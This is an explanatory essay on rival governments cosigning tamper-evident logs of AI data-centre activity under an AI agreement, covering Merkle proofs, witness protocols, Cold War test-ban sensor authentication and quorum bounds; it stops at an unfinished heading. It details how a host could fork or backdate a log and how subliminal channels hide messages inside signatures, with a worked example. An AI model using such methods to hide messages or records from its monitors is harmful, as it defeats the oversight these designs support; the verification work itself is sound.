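# Rival states as cosigning witnesses of each other's AI activity logs

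## Activity logs, checkpoints and what a rival state signs

A cosigned activity log is an organisation's record of what its computer systems do, with short summaries that outside parties sign at regular intervals. Once they have signed, the organisation risks detection if it rewrites the record or shows different versions to different readers. The method comes from internet security, where it protects the certificates that identify websites and the code packages that programmers download. It would work in much the same way in an international agreement on AI. A state or laboratory that has accepted limits on its AI work would log the activity in its data centres, and other governments, including hostile ones, would sign the summaries. No working arrangement of this kind between states has come to light, although published specifications exist for most of the components.

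Using an adversary as a witness creates problems that civilian logs rarely face. It may refuse to sign in order to extract a concession, or falsely accuse the log's owner of keeping two versions. If the owner does keep a doctored second version, a friendly government may sign both. How serious these dangers are depends on what a signature commits the signer to.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. They say inspectors must check two things: that the computing work a state declares is what the state claims and follows the rules, and that the state is not also doing large amounts of undeclared work. A log is a form of declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements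 About AI Development* (2025) describes data-centre operators keeping registries of what their chips did. A mutually trusted facility could later use a registry to re-run a piece of work and see whether it matches the record. The registry is of little use if the operator can alter it before an inspection.

AI agents carry out tasks by themselves and call software tools as they go, and each action can become an entry in the log. Developers have only recently applied tamper-evident logging to agents. In February, *Right to History* (2026) claimed that nobody had yet used the technique to audit agents' actions at the operating-system level. By September, *NovaFabric* (2026) had adopted outside cosigning for its logs of agent runs. It keeps a separate log for each customer on a shared system, so its setting is commercial rather than diplomatic.

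The host is the party that runs the log. A witness is a party that checks the host's summaries and signs them. Its signature is called a cosignature because the host signs the summaries too.

### Hashes, trees and checkpoints

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, usually 32 bytes. The same data always give the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A host that hands over the hash of a document therefore commits itself to the wording without disclosing it.

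For a log with millions of entries the host needs one hash that covers everything and is cheap to extend. A Merkle tree provides it. Under the definition by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, the host hashes each entry, joins the results in pairs, hashes each pair, and goes on pairing until a single value remains, the root. With ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

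hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)

hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two below the total, so the number of entries alone determines the tree's shape.

In a log of seven entries with hashes h1 to h7, the left branch of the hash tree covers entries 1 to 4. h12 is the hash of the pair h1 and h2, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4, and h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34. The right branch, h567, covers entries 5 to 7, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h567. A checkpoint is a short text that the host signs. Its three essential lines give the name of the log, the number of entries, and the root. Anyone with the checkpoint for these seven entries has a commitment to all of them, in order, without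 having read any.

A reader may have saved the root when the log had only three entries. That older root was the hash of h12 and h3. To show that the seven-entry log only adds to the older one, the host sends a consistency proof, here the four hashes h3, h4, h12 and h567. The reader hashes h12 with h3 and compares the result with the saved root. The reader then uses the same two values to compute the new root. Hashing h3 with h4 gives h34, h12 with h34 gives h1234, and h1234 with h567 gives the root of the new tree. If the two results match the saved root and the new root, the first three entries are the same in both logs. Laurie and colleagues state that such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. For a billion entries that is 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

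The host can prove that a single entry is in the log in the same way. To show an inspector that the seven-entry log contains entry 4, it discloses that entry with h3, h12 and h567, and the inspector recomputes the root without seeing the other six entries.

None of this stops a host from showing different readers different trees, because every proof will check out within each tree. Two versions of one log form a fork, or split view, if neither extends the other. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a host can evade their auditing by showing different clients inconsistent views of a log, and they leave the remedy out of their specification. One remedy is to have a set of independent witnesses cosign each checkpoint before any client accepts it, which *NovaFabric* credits to a protocol by Syta and colleagues.

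### One signing round

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure in detail. It is published by the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), which runs like an open-source software project. The maintainers of each document decide on changes without seeking consensus, and those who disagree can publish their own version. States that adopted the protocol would do well to specify a numbered version in their agreement, since the maintainers can revise the text.

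Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the host starts a round by sending the witness the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, a consistency proof from that size to the new one, and the new checkpoint, signed by the host. In the specification's sample request, the log has grown from 20,852,014 to 20,852,163 entries, and the proof needs at most 26 hashes. The witness then makes the following checks.

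| What the witness checks | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|
| It knows a log of this name | 404 |
| The signature on the checkpoint matches a key it trusts for that log | 403 |
| The old size is not larger than the new size | 400 |
| The old size equals the size it last signed for this log, or zero if it never signed | 409, with the size it has on record |
| The consistency proof leads from the old tree to the new one | 422 |
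| If the two sizes are equal, the two roots are equal too | 409 |

If all the checks pass, the witness saves the new checkpoint to its own storage before returning its cosignature. The protocol requires the witness to compare checkpoint sizes and store the result in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a witness handling two requests at once could sign the larger checkpoint and then overwrite its record with the smaller one, and the host could later obtain its signature on a history without the newest entries.

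A witness may refuse to sign even when the host has done nothing wrong. A host that has lost track of the witness's last signature will send the wrong old size, and the 409 reply gives the correct one so the host can retry. A failed proof is more serious, and the witness may keep the request because it could be evidence against the host.

Each cosignature is dated. According to *tlog cosignature*, the C2SP document that defines the format, it states that at the given time the largest consistent tree the witness had observed for this log had the given root. The host may add further lines to a checkpoint, but by default the witness vouches for nothing in them. That should reassure a government that fears its signature will be taken as approval of the host's conduct, because if the host inserted a line declaring itself in compliance, the rival's cosignature would not endorse it. A newer text,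 *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, recommends that new systems use a type of signature that resists quantum computers. It takes 2,420 bytes where the older type took 64, but the extra storage is minor for states that may need to rely on a signature decades later. The same text lets a cosigner attach extra statements to its signature, such as a statement that it also holds a full copy of the log, provided that the basic meaning stays intact.

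### Host A deletes an entry

Suppose A is a host, with witnesses B, C, D, E and F. B signs a checkpoint when A's log has three entries. By the time the log has grown to seven, A's government has decided it should never have admitted to the training run recorded in entry 2. A deletes that entry and closes the gap, leaving a log of six entries, which are the old entries 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

A sends B a checkpoint for the six-entry log, with 3 as the old size. The proof must contain hashes that combine to the three-entry root B has stored, and the only ones A can find are h12 and h3, both from the original log. The same hashes must also lead up to the new root, but A computed that root from a tree in which entry 3 directly follows entry 1. To meet both conditions, A would need two different inputs with the same hash, which a hash function rules out in practice, so the proof fails and B replies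 with 422.

A's other options also fail. If A gives the old size as zero, as if B had never signed, B returns 409 and the number 3. If A offers a different three-entry log, B refuses because the roots differ, even though the sizes match. A two-entry log fails because it is smaller than the one B signed.

Whether C signs the edited log depends on what C last signed. If C signed the same three-entry checkpoint as B, the edited log fails there for the same reason. But suppose C signed when the log held only entry 1, and then missed some rounds. A sends C the edited log with 1 as the old size and a proof of three hashes. The proof is valid because the edited log does extend the one C saw, so C signs. From then on, A extends the original log for B and the edited log for C, and every round succeeds with both witnesses. Both have followed the protocol, but A has broken the rule in *tlog checkpoint*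 that forbids a log to sign a checkpoint that no consistency proof can link, in either direction, to one it signed earlier.

If B and C never compare checkpoints, the fork can last indefinitely. If they do, they can ask A for a proof that B's seven-entry log extends C's six-entry log, and A cannot supply one. B could also start the comparison alone by forwarding A's checkpoint to C, because under the protocol a witness checks the log's signature on a checkpoint but not who sent the request. Two checkpoints with the same size and different roots would prove on their own that A forked the log. If the sizes differ, the case depends largely on A's failure to supply the proof, for which A may offer an innocent excuse.

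How far the deception spreads depends on the remaining witnesses. If D has followed B's version, and E and F have followed C's, both versions pass when the parties to the agreement accept any checkpoint with two cosignatures. If the parties require all five, neither passes, but a single missing signature would also block an honest log. The right quorum (the number of cosignatures required) depends on how many witnesses might sign both versions and how many might refuse to sign.

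A can also avoid a fork and quietly leave C on an old checkpoint while B receives the latest one. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes from a signature-logging project, describes this attack. A party watching the log keeps receiving the same old state, or a slowly advancing one, while another party accepts a harmful entry the watcher has not yet seen. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because every signed statement was true. The notes propose timestamps so that a watcher can tell whether a checkpoint is current. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves the wider problem open, with only a placeholder for its section on how watchers should obtain fresh checkpoints. States could agree by treaty that all witnesses exchange checkpoints directly, which is easier for five governments with a standing channel than for an open network of strangers.

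### What a cosignature proves

Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, gives the most careful list of what a witnessed log does and does not establish. It is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. Its design suits a secretive host because entries stay on the host's own machines and only the checkpoints and their proofs go to the witnesses.

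A reader can conclude from a series of witnessed checkpoints that each entry existed by the time of the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it, that the host has not removed, reordered or rewritten entries since then, and that any stretch of the log the host presents as complete has no gaps. The checkpoints don't establish the earliest time an entry could have been written, so a host can write a record on Tuesday, date it Monday and log it with Tuesday's batch. The host can backdate a record by up to the interval between checkpoints plus the time a witness takes to respond, which is seventy minutes with hourly checkpoints and a witness that answers within ten minutes.

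A single cosignature is weaker evidence than the series. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message to the Sigsum mailing list, Sigsum developer Niels Möller asked what one shows. Möller's answer was that the witness has seen this state of the log and so has the information it needs to notice a later inconsistency. In a later message, Möller listed three claims the witness makes by signing: it observed this tree, the tree was the newest it had seen at the stated time, and the tree includes every entry it ever cosigned for this log. The last claim is trivially true if the witness has never signed before. A government that receives one checkpoint with B's cosignature should therefore ask for the earlier ones too.

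Cosignatures do not show that a log's entries are true, however many there are. A witness sees only commitments, not contents, so if A's log describes a weapons-related training run as weather modelling, B will still sign. Mih calls such a log "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". To test the content, inspectors need another method, such as re-running logged work in a trusted facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists as a major downside of that approach the facility's need for access to the code, which is among the most sensitive things an AI developer owns.

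A cosignature also does not show that the host recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for logging the actions of AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not ensure that every event reaches it. The word "complete" can mislead a negotiator, because a log may have no gaps between its first and last entries even if half of the host's agents never wrote to it. For the same reason, a witnessed log does not rule out a second, unwitnessed one. Keeping a secret second log is a different offence from the fork in the example, where A showed two versions of the same log. The host need never show the secret log to anyone, so witnesses cannot find it by comparing what they were shown.

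*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrowing this gap by placing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all traffic. The verifying state would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the underlying data so it could produce any records the verifier later challenges. If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. So 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent with a probability of about 96 per cent, regardless of the volume of traffic.

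This would provide something independent to check a log against. However, it is still only a design, and it assumes physical monitoring of the building so that no cable bypasses the taps. It targets the covert removal of results from the data centre and does not directly prevent covert work inside. It also does not cover data centres that the host has hidden altogether, for which Baker and colleagues look to other sources, such as whistleblowers and national intelligence.

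Mih also sets rules that apply once a host has chosen to publish checkpoints, and two of them matter especially between rivals. The host must declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that every witness notices when one is missing. Each checkpoint also refers to the previous one, and a witness must check that this reference matches the last checkpoint it accepted. If it doesn't match, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that the host has altered the log, not as an error to retry.

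The C2SP protocol is less strict, because the host builds a separate proof for each witness, starting from the last checkpoint that witness signed. Read literally, Mih's rule means that a witness that missed one checkpoint, whether through an outage or by refusing to sign, would have to treat the next one as tampering unless the host first supplied the missing one. This causes little trouble among cooperating companies, but a hostile witness could use it as a pretext to allege tampering. States would therefore probably want the C2SP handling of old sizes together with Mih's declared interval.

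### Why a rival's signature matters if the rival keeps copies

B can protect itself without signing anything, as long as it stores A's signed checkpoints. When A sends a new checkpoint, B can ask for proof that it is consistent with any older one, and a rewritten log will fail this test. Programs that use the Go programming language's checksum database, a log of the contents of code packages, already check each signed root against their own record of earlier ones. The C2SP protocol requires a witness to remember only the latest checkpoint, but Mih recommends that witnesses keep all of them, and a rival has good reason to do so. This takes little storage, since ten years of hourly checkpoints come to about 88,000 short texts.

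B's cosignature is mainly useful to others. A government that did not watch A's log, or an arbitrator who arrives after a dispute has begun, cannot otherwise know which checkpoints A issued at the time. Möller describes the cosignature as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to undo. It also serves A as a receipt, because once B has signed, B cannot plausibly claim that A never delivered the checkpoint, or that A invented the entries under it a year later.

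The value of that receipt depends partly on who signs it. The date on a cosignature comes from the witness's own clock, so an arbitrator has to take it on trust, and a friendly government might backdate a signature to help A cover a gap. B has no such motive, so if B certifies that a record existed by 3 March, few will suspect it of doing A a favour. If B's date is too late, A can see that when the signature arrives and protest at once. This is the main attraction of rivals as witnesses, but it also gives them leverage, because A and third parties get most of the benefit from B's signature and B can do without it.

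### What log size and signing rhythm give away

B can see how many entries the log has from each checkpoint and how quickly it grows from the series. According to Mih, checkpoints reveal nothing else. The consistency proof sent with each checkpoint adds a few hashes, some of them of single entries. These are harmless unless B can guess an entry's contents and test the guess, which a host can prevent by mixing a random value into each record before hashing it.

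The log's size and how its growth varies over time matter to an intelligence service, though. A jump in daily entries might reveal the start of a large agent deployment, and a sudden drop might reveal a power failure or a cyberattack. The difference between weekdays and weekends could hint at how much of the work still waits for human staff. If A issues checkpoints only when there is something to log, their timing reveals the same information.

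Padding hides most of this. The host signs on a fixed schedule and adds dummy entries to bring each batch up to a fixed total. If real activity varies between 40,000 and 90,000 entries an hour and A pads every hour to 100,000, B sees the log grow at a constant rate. Mih allows for padding with reserved entries but defines no scheme, so the parties would have to write one. The fixed total must be higher than any real peak. Otherwise, the host would have to either reveal a surge or hold entries back for a later batch, and it could alter those entries before signing them. Inspectors also need the right to have any dummy entry opened, which requires the host to disclose the data behind the hash and prevents it from passing off an inconvenient record as filler.

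## Designs for sharing authentication between adversaries, from test-ban sensors to AI agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when engineers worked out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Each country would bury seismic sensors on the other's territory to detect underground explosions, so each would depend on data from devices its adversary hosted. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on how both could trust the data. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he presented what he called a complete technical solution, developed at Sandia over nearly two decades.

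Simmons calls the country where the sensor stands the host and the country that wants its data the monitor. He assumes that both will deceive. He also assumes that the sensor works, so the only remaining threat is that someone forges readings, alters them or resends old ones. The monitor wants to know that each reading came from the sensor unchanged. The host wants to be sure that the device sends only seismic data and that the monitor can't fake evidence of an explosion. An arbitrator or another government wants to be able to tell which of the two is lying without trusting either.

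Physical tampering was the easier problem. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter that draws on Simmons's work, describes a steel tube of sensors that engineers would lower into a drill hole and seal in with concrete. Any attempt to dig the tube out would shake its seismometers, which would record the disturbance. Random inspections would provide a further check.

### Why one side cannot hold the key alone

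A sensor can authenticate a reading by adding a pattern the monitor expects and encrypting the two together. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sender adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits as one block. A host that doesn't know the key can send an invented block, but the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is one in 65,536.

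This protects the monitor, but the host can't see what a foreign device is transmitting from its territory. If the monitor gives the host the key in advance, the host can read the messages but also forge them, because the same key encrypts and decrypts. As a compromise, the monitor can hand over each key as soon as the message has gone out. The host learns only afterwards whether the device was spying, which Simmons thought might be an unacceptable risk with a very long message.

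Public-key cryptography, which uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt, solves this part of the problem. The host has the decrypting key from the start and reads every message before passing it on, but it can't forge one without the encrypting key. Omura (1990), in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, describes a test-ban sensor of this kind. A sealed module signs each block of seismic data, which then goes to both governments and perhaps to a United Nations site. Omura concludes that this design seems to satisfy both countries.

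The host should not accept a design in which the monitor knows the signing key. A monitor that built the module and kept a copy of the key could forge a flawless record of an explosion that never happened. The host would know the record was false but could not prove it. *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* describes this weakness in the authentication codes known at the time. A sender could disown a genuine message, or a receiver could attribute an invented one to the sender, and the victim could not prove the deception to a third party.

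Governments could also disown signed data by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected and the signature was forged. *Nuclear Command and Control* proposes that the sensor package generate its own key after both sides have sealed the package, so that no official ever has the key. The side that built the package might still have hidden something inside, so several proposals had the builder make multiple packages and let the other side take apart a sample. If the builder makes ten and the other side dismantles nine at random, a single doctored package has a one in ten chance of ending up in the ground. If two are doctored, at least one is certain to be dismantled. This works only if taking a device apart reveals everything in it, which is much harder to ensure for a modern processor than for a seismometer.

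### Simmons's chained channels

Simmons's 1988 scheme links two or more private authentication channels in a chain, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In a simple version, the package would hold an American signing unit and a Soviet one, each with its own key, and a reading would count as genuine only with both signatures. Neither country could forge a reading alone, so the United States could not fabricate evidence of an explosion and the Soviet Union could not fabricate readings that hid one. An arbitrator could accept a reading with both signatures because faking it would require the two adversaries to work together. If the arbitrator was worried about such collusion, a third unit could be added.

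Simmons claims four properties for the scheme:

- No party has to keep any of the data secret from another at any time.
- No group smaller than all the parties together can produce a forgery that escapes detection.
- No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
- Third parties, such as arbitrators, have logical grounds for accepting the data as authentic.

The third property is the least obvious. Suppose the Soviet Union published its own key to cast doubt on an embarrassing record. The United States would still trust the record because of the American signature. An arbitrator with its own unit in the package would trust it too, but an arbitrator without one could not be sure the record was real, because the United States could now forge both signatures. Outsiders who expect to settle disputes therefore have a reason to contribute their own unit from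 the start.

When many countries belong to a treaty, every member may want to check the data. With a shared secret key, each government able to check a reading could also forge one. In 1996 a Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for monitoring by many states, and advised using it at all critical stations of the treaty's International Monitoring System. The volume of data was another reason to prefer public-key signatures, because the alternative was a code that needs a fresh secret key for each message. The sensors in *Nuclear Command and Control* send about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) a day.

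### Messages hidden in a signature

A host that reads everything a device sends may still miss some of the information it conveys. Simmons discovered this through a plan for counting missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles around at random, and observers would not be able to tell whether a truck was carrying one, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, for full or empty, and an American station would forward it to Moscow. If the sensor could secretly send ten more bits, enough to number 1,024 silos, the Soviet Union would learn which silos to target.

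Simmons called such a hidden route a subliminal channel. In its simplest form, two different encrypted blocks decrypt to the same message. The host decrypts whichever one it receives, finds the message it expected and passes the block on. The receiver notes which of the two arrived and learns one extra bit. In a scheme like the one with 16 zeros, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery. Hiding ten bits would leave six for authentication, and the chance that a random forgery passes would rise from one in 65,536 to one in 64.

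With some digital signatures the hidden message costs nothing, because the signer has to choose a random number anyway. Simmons demonstrates this on a scheme by ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number p and a base w. The signer has a secret number u and publishes k, the remainder when wᵘ is divided by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r that has no factor in common with p − 1 and finds x and y from two equations, where "mod" means the remainder after division:

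x = wʳ mod p

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can verify it by checking that wᵐ and kˣ × xʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p. To send a hidden message, the signer uses the message in place of the random r. An accomplice who knows u can then solve the second equation for the message.

An example with small numbers shows how the host can verify a signature without detecting the hidden message. If p is 23, w is 5 and u is 7, then k is 17. The sensor's open message is 15 and its hidden message is 5. Then x is the remainder of 5⁵ on division by 23, which is 20. The second equation becomes 15 = 140 + 5y mod 22, so y is 19. The host calculates that 5¹⁵ and 17²⁰ × 20¹⁹ both leave a remainder of 19 on division by 23, accepts the signature as valid and forwards the message. The accomplice in Moscow, who knows that u is 7, solves 15 = 140 + 19r mod 22 and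 recovers the hidden message, 5.

With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons argues that detecting the channel would be as hard for an outsider as breaking the signature scheme. The accomplice does not need the secret number to read a short message. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the signer can try random numbers until agreed positions in the signature contain the right bits. Ten bits would take about 1,000 attempts, which a computer can easily make.

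The missile plan never went ahead, but the discovery explains why a host should want to control how a foreign device signs, as well as read what it sends. One remedy is to use a signature scheme without a random number, such as RSA, so that the signer has nothing to choose. Another is for the host to help choose the number. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) casts the host as an "active warden". The name comes from Simmons's example of two prisoners who exchange letters that their warden reads. An active warden also alters the letters to remove anything the prisoners may have hidden.

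In Desmedt's signature protocol, the device picks a random number and sends the host a commitment to it, which is an encrypted form that the device can't later open as a different number. The host replies with its own random number, and the device has to sign using the product of the two. The device then opens its commitment so that the host can check the result. Because the device commits before it sees the host's number, it can't steer the product towards a hidden message. The host can't steer it either, because it chooses its number while the device's is still encrypted.

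Desmedt considers this protocol less practical than a companion version, which only authenticates messages. The companion version has a serious weakness in a dispute between states, because a message loses its validity once the receiver has checked it or a set time has passed. The monitor can confirm that a reading is genuine but cannot prove this to an arbitrator a year later. Under this method, a device can still convey one bit by breaking off the exchange, although the host will notice, and it can vary the timing of its signals, which requires a separate remedy. Desmedt adds that the protocols can work with two wardens who do not trust each other.

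### What carries over to a cosigned log

In the test-ban design, the monitor's device produced the data on the host's territory. But the host's own systems write the entries in an AI activity log, so several of Simmons's conclusions change.

The host has less to fear from hidden messages. A rival witness could hide a few bits in its cosignature or in the time it signs. If the timestamp is precise to the second and the witness has ten minutes to respond, it can choose among 600 values, enough for nine bits. But the witness signs on its own computers at home, where it has none of the host's secrets to leak. The danger returns if A lets a rival's equipment into its data centres, or signs checkpoints with a device that B helped to build. Such a device could leak A's secrets through the signatures on A's own checkpoints, which A sends to B every hour. A should therefore build its own signing device,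 or insist on a signature scheme that leaves the device no choices in which to hide information.

Simmons's first guarantee, that no party has to keep data secret from another, holds for checkpoints, proofs and cosignatures but not for the log entries. The sensor's host could accept full openness because ground tremors reveal little beyond what the treaty intends. AI log entries may describe commercial or military work, so a host might refuse the arrangement if witnesses could read them.

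The guarantee against forgery weakens further. A test-ban host could not falsify a reading even at the outset, because the sealed package signed it before anyone could touch it, but a log's host can write a false entry without help. Witnesses cannot invent a checkpoint without A's signature, but unless the quorum is all five, A can pass off a second version without every witness's help.

The guarantee that no single party can reduce the others' confidence fails if a witness can leave a checkpoint short of the quorum by refusing to sign. Simmons's scheme did not have to handle a refusal to sign a particular reading, because its sealed units signed automatically, whereas a witness state can decide every hour whether to sign. A government could still cut a unit's power or cable, but Simmons did not set out to prevent that form of cheating.

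States could recover some of the sensor's protection by sealing the witnesses' machines too. B would build a machine that signs any checkpoint that passes the checks, A would inspect it, and both would seal it and place it in a neutral country. B could still demand its removal, but that would openly break the agreement and be harder to explain away than a missed signature. B would also have to be confident that nobody could extract its key from a machine it no longer controls.

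A host may also try to disown its checkpoints by claiming that someone stole its key, much as a government might have blamed a defector. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, point out that Simmons's "authentication without secrecy" leaves the message open but still depends on a secret key, and fails completely once an adversary extracts it. They contrast secrets with information that many parties are meant to know, which can be protected by comparing copies kept in several places, most of them hard for an attacker to alter. Checkpoints saved by rival governments fit this description well. A thief with A's key can sign a new history but cannot remove the old checkpoints from B's archive or supply the cosignatures that other witnesses gave at the time.

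For the same reason, witnesses may be wise to use different signature schemes. Simmons had also built a subliminal channel into a fast scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, and J. M. Pollard broke that scheme within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work. If all five witnesses used one scheme, one such break would cast doubt on every cosignature in the archive.

Simmons's assurance to third parties applies only partly here. An arbitrator has good reason to accept that A had committed to a history by a given date, but not that the history is true.

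### Who would keep the records under an AI agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes registries of chip use that data-centre operators would keep. Cosigned checkpoints would fix a registry's contents before the operator knew which work inspectors would re-run.

With the cable taps that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose, the verifying state holds only hashes of the traffic, and an arbitrator could face the problem that Simmons identified. If the host produces data that do not match a hash, the host may accuse the verifier of altering the hash, and the verifier may accuse the host of altering the data. An arbitrator could settle the dispute only if both sides had signed each batch of hashes when it left the building. The verifier's signature would serve as a receipt, much like a cosignature on a checkpoint.

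Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* comes closest to Simmons's idea that each party should have to trust only its own part. The post proposes building a mutually trusted device from processors that are each trusted by only one side. It relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that more than one device receives the same signal. A splitter contains no computing logic, so it gives either side far less to suspect. Each government could use its own processor to observe the traffic and monitor the other's processor. This suits AI hardware better than the old method of taking sample devices apart, because modern chips are too complex for an inspector to be sure of finding everything. But two processors can give conflicting reports, and an outsider would then need signed records from both to work out what had happened.

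None of these proposals appears to have rival governments cosign the host's log. They focus on convincing the verifying state, whereas a cosignature mainly helps convince others. Using rivals as cosigning witnesses would combine work on treaty verification with work on public logs, but no one has yet designed such a system in detail.

Such a design would have to deal with faults, which Simmons left aside by assuming that the equipment worked. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a hash might fail to verify because of deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an unusual case. Cheating becomes less risky if governments accept malfunction as an excuse every time, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if every error is treated as a violation. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms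 look like and where they come from.

A cosigned log has the same ambiguity, because a corrupted disk and a deliberate deletion can both cause a consistency proof to fail. Whatever the cause, a rival witness has reason to call it tampering, and the host has reason to call it a fault. The parties could agree on a period, say 48 hours, in which the host may restore the log from a backup and supply a valid proof. An honest host with a good backup would lose little, and a host that had deleted an entry would have to restore it to produce the proof.

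## Proofs about how many witnesses are needed

In the example of host A's forked log, both versions got enough cosignatures under a quorum of two, while a quorum of five would have let any one witness block an honest log. A simple counting argument shows which quorums avoid both problems and how many witnesses are needed for such a quorum to exist.

Let n be the number of witnesses and k the quorum. Up to w witnesses may withhold their cosignatures from a valid checkpoint, and up to d may double-sign, which means cosigning both versions of a forked log. The rest follow the protocol, so they never sign two checkpoints unless one extends the other.

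### Why two quorums overlap

A fork succeeds if both versions collect k cosignatures. That takes 2k signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, for example, the two versions need eight signatures, and at least three witnesses must have signed twice. The fork fails if no more than two are willing to. In general, the parties can block every fork if

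2k − n > d, which is the same as k > (n + d)/2

Any lower quorum is unsafe, because the host can get all d double-signers to sign both versions and split the other witnesses between the versions as evenly as possible. Each version then gets at least (n + d)/2 signatures, rounded down, so both meet any quorum up to that number.

The quorum also has to be low enough for an honest log to survive refusals. If w witnesses withhold, n − w signatures remain, so

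k ≤ n − w

Both conditions can hold only if n − w is greater than (n + d)/2. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives n > 2w + d, or in whole numbers

n ≥ 2w + d + 1

With the minimum number of witnesses, only one quorum works, k = w + d + 1.

| | No double-signer | One double-signer | Two double-signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withholder | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| One withholder | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
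| Two withholders | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Three withholders | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

A log needs two extra witnesses for each one that might withhold its signature, and one extra for each that might double-sign. Withholding requires two because lowering the quorum by one to allow for a refusal reduces the minimum overlap between any two quorums by two witnesses.

If the number of witnesses is fixed, a larger quorum tolerates more double-signers but fewer refusals. With A's five witnesses, a quorum of three survives two refusals but fails if a single witness double-signs. A quorum of four survives one refusal and two double-signers, and a quorum of five survives four double-signers but no refusals.

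None of this requires the witnesses to talk to each other. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes a protocol for public logs in which witnesses reach a loose form of consensus without interacting. This prevents split views instead of only detecting them later. Governments that barely communicate could still witness the same log.

### The same bounds in computer science

Computer scientists have studied this problem in systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by Malkhi and Reiter, was the first study of the conditions quorums must meet to keep data available and consistent under such faults.

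If the same f witnesses may either withhold or double-sign, then w and d both equal f, and the formula becomes n ≥ 3f + 1 with a quorum of 2f + 1. This matches a classic result in Bracha and Toueg's *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, which studies n processes that exchange messages with no limit on delays. If faulty processes can send false messages, agreement requires ⌈(2n + 1)/3⌉ correct processes, which is three when n is four. If faulty processes can only stop, a bare majority of correct ones is enough, which matches the formula with d set to zero.

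A treaty is more likely to involve different numbers of withholders and double-signers. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) analyses this kind of mixture. A machine commits an omission failure, such as withholding, if it doesn't send a required message but sends nothing wrong. It commits a commission failure, such as double-signing, if it breaks the protocol in any other way. The system needs 2u + r + 1 machines to keep running through u failures, of which up to r may be commission failures. With u = 2 and r = 1, that is six machines, one more than a system needs if it only has to survive two crashes.

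UpRight's results also stay correct under any number of omission failures. The same is true of a cosigned log, since witnesses that withhold cosignatures can stop new checkpoints from reaching the quorum but can't help a fork reach it.

Cosigning is easier than full Byzantine agreement, in which the machines must also agree on the order of events, often over several rounds. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0010* explains this difference in describing part of KERI, a system in which the owner of a digital identity keeps a log of its keys and witnesses sign receipts for the entries. The owner has already put the entries in order, so the witnesses only have to confirm them.

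The simpler task doesn't reduce the number of witnesses needed. *KID0010* summarizes the usual theory, in which agreement among 2F + 1 nodes is safe when F are faulty because the F + 1 honest nodes form a majority. But a dishonest host can show the honest nodes different versions. If there are three witnesses and one signs both versions while the other two each sign a different one, both versions get two signatures, and anyone who accepts two out of three can be deceived.

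### Möller's table and the 8-of-15 rule

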